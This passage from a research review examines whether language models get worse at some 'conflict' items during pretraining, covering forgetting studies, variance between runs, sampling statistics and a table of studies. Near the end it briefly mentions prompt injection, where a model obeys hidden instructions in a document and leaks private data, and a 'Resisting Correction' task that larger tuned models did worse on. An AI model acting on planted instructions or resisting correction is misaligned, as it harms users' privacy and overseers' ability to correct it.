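Chang, Tu and Bergen looked at individual tokens in five pretraining runs. Tokens that were unlikely given the previous four tokens were the most likely to be forgotten, and this mattered more than how rare the token was overall. The right answers to conflict items are often unlikely in this way, because they go against the usual continuation. Forgetting is therefore probably concentrated on tokens where a shortcut would do harm, although a rising loss on a token doesn't always mean the model is getting worse.

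Repeated runs also produce similar results. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the 50 PolyPythias runs, only two stood out from others of the same size, both with sudden spikes in their loss. Even with similar scores, agreement between runs on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Consistent results also don't rule out a decline, since average accuracy fell for a time in four of the five model sizes. On four of the eight benchmarks, every model did about as well as guessing, so those tests could hardly have revealed the loss of a skill.

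In larger models, scores on ordinary benchmarks mostly improve or stay level. *EvoLM* (2025) reports steady gains for models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters as training grew from 10 to 320 billion tokens, although the gains became small beyond 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues found that Olmo 3's scores on ten ordinary datasets changed smoothly.

These results are good evidence against widespread damage, but they involve too few tasks to show that declines are rare. Even if 26 per cent of all tasks got worse, a random sample of ten would contain no declines about 5 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 randomly chosen tasks with no declines.

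### Biases in the evidence

The choice of tasks can bias estimates of how often performance declines. Estimates will be too high if researchers test tasks where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer, and too low if they use benchmarks that developers selected for their smoothly rising scores.

Few model families have public checkpoints, so the studies overlap. At least seven use Pythia models, and a peculiarity of Pythia's training text could affect the results of all of those studies. Most of the models are also small by current standards. The Anthropic results are rare evidence from a commercial developer's training runs, available only because the company gave the contest's organisers access to research models older than the first Claude.

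| Study | What it tested | What got worse | Did it last? | Was a shortcut shown to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and Bergen | 12 selected tasks, 8 models | 5 tasks, and 3 more in the largest models | Mostly | No |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 11 selected tasks, 8 models | 9 tasks in larger models | Mostly | No |
| Bunzeck and Zarrieß | 67 grammar tests, 6 models | Fewer than 22% of curves | Sometimes | No |
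| Michaelov and Arnett | 1 grammar rule, 50 runs | Conflict items | No | No, but the errors fit one |
| Dahiya and Blondin | 1 name task, several models | Accuracy fell below chance | Usually not | Yes, at the low point |
| Li and Sreedhar | 1 pronoun rule, 6 public models | The smallest Pythia models | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues | 27 datasets, 4 models | Scores swung repeatedly | No | No, but the training text had an effect |

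No row of the table combines a large, representative set of tasks with a test of the cause. Multiplying rates from different rows would not make up for this, because the rates come from different tasks and models.

### Occurrence, frequency and practical harm

It is well established that models get worse at some conflict items during pretraining. This happens in several model families, with different kinds of cue, and sometimes in models with tens of billions of parameters. The effect of scale depends on the cue. Larger models rely less on plain word frequency, but they are better at recalling quotations and spotting patterns in examples, so a familiar quotation or a pattern can mislead them more. Very large models sometimes learn to avoid these mistakes too.

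It is much less certain whether such declines are common. The share of ill-behaved curves on grammar tests falls to between 15 and 20 per cent in the larger Pythia models, and only some of those curves end below their peak. Late shortcuts must account for an even smaller share, but there is too little evidence to estimate it. Nobody has published a comparable count that also tests for shortcuts in models the size of Olmo 3 or larger.

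Comparisons between finished models give a rough idea of how often performance worsens with scale on broader sets of tasks. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, cites 12 out of 204 tasks (6 per cent) for BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. In the paper's own tests on five standard benchmarks, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 questions (8 per cent), while the larger models did better on 715. Long-winded answers seem to cause most of the larger models' disadvantage on the 115 questions, since asking them to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. These figures do not measure declines during training, and they include failures that have nothing to do with shortcuts.

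There is little evidence that late shortcuts make models noticeably worse at the tasks people use them for. The contest offered a grand prize and five second prizes for especially important examples, but the organisers awarded none, partly because many entries did not show serious consequences outside the test. Prompt Injection comes closest to a practical problem, since a model that obeys instructions hidden in a document could leak private data.

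Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining, which can reduce the problem or make it worse. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which training on human preferences reversed the trend towards repeating misconceptions. But on the Resisting Correction task, larger models fell behind smaller ones more sharply after such training. A decline in a base model therefore isn't enough to predict how the finished assistant will behave.

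Little is known about how scale affects the practical harm. Ordinary scores are steadier in large open models than in small ones, which is reassuring, but the Olmo 3 checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens differed considerably after further training. Unless the developers of the strongest models publish results on conflict items, outsiders can't tell whether the problem disappears at that scale or only takes forms that existing tests miss.
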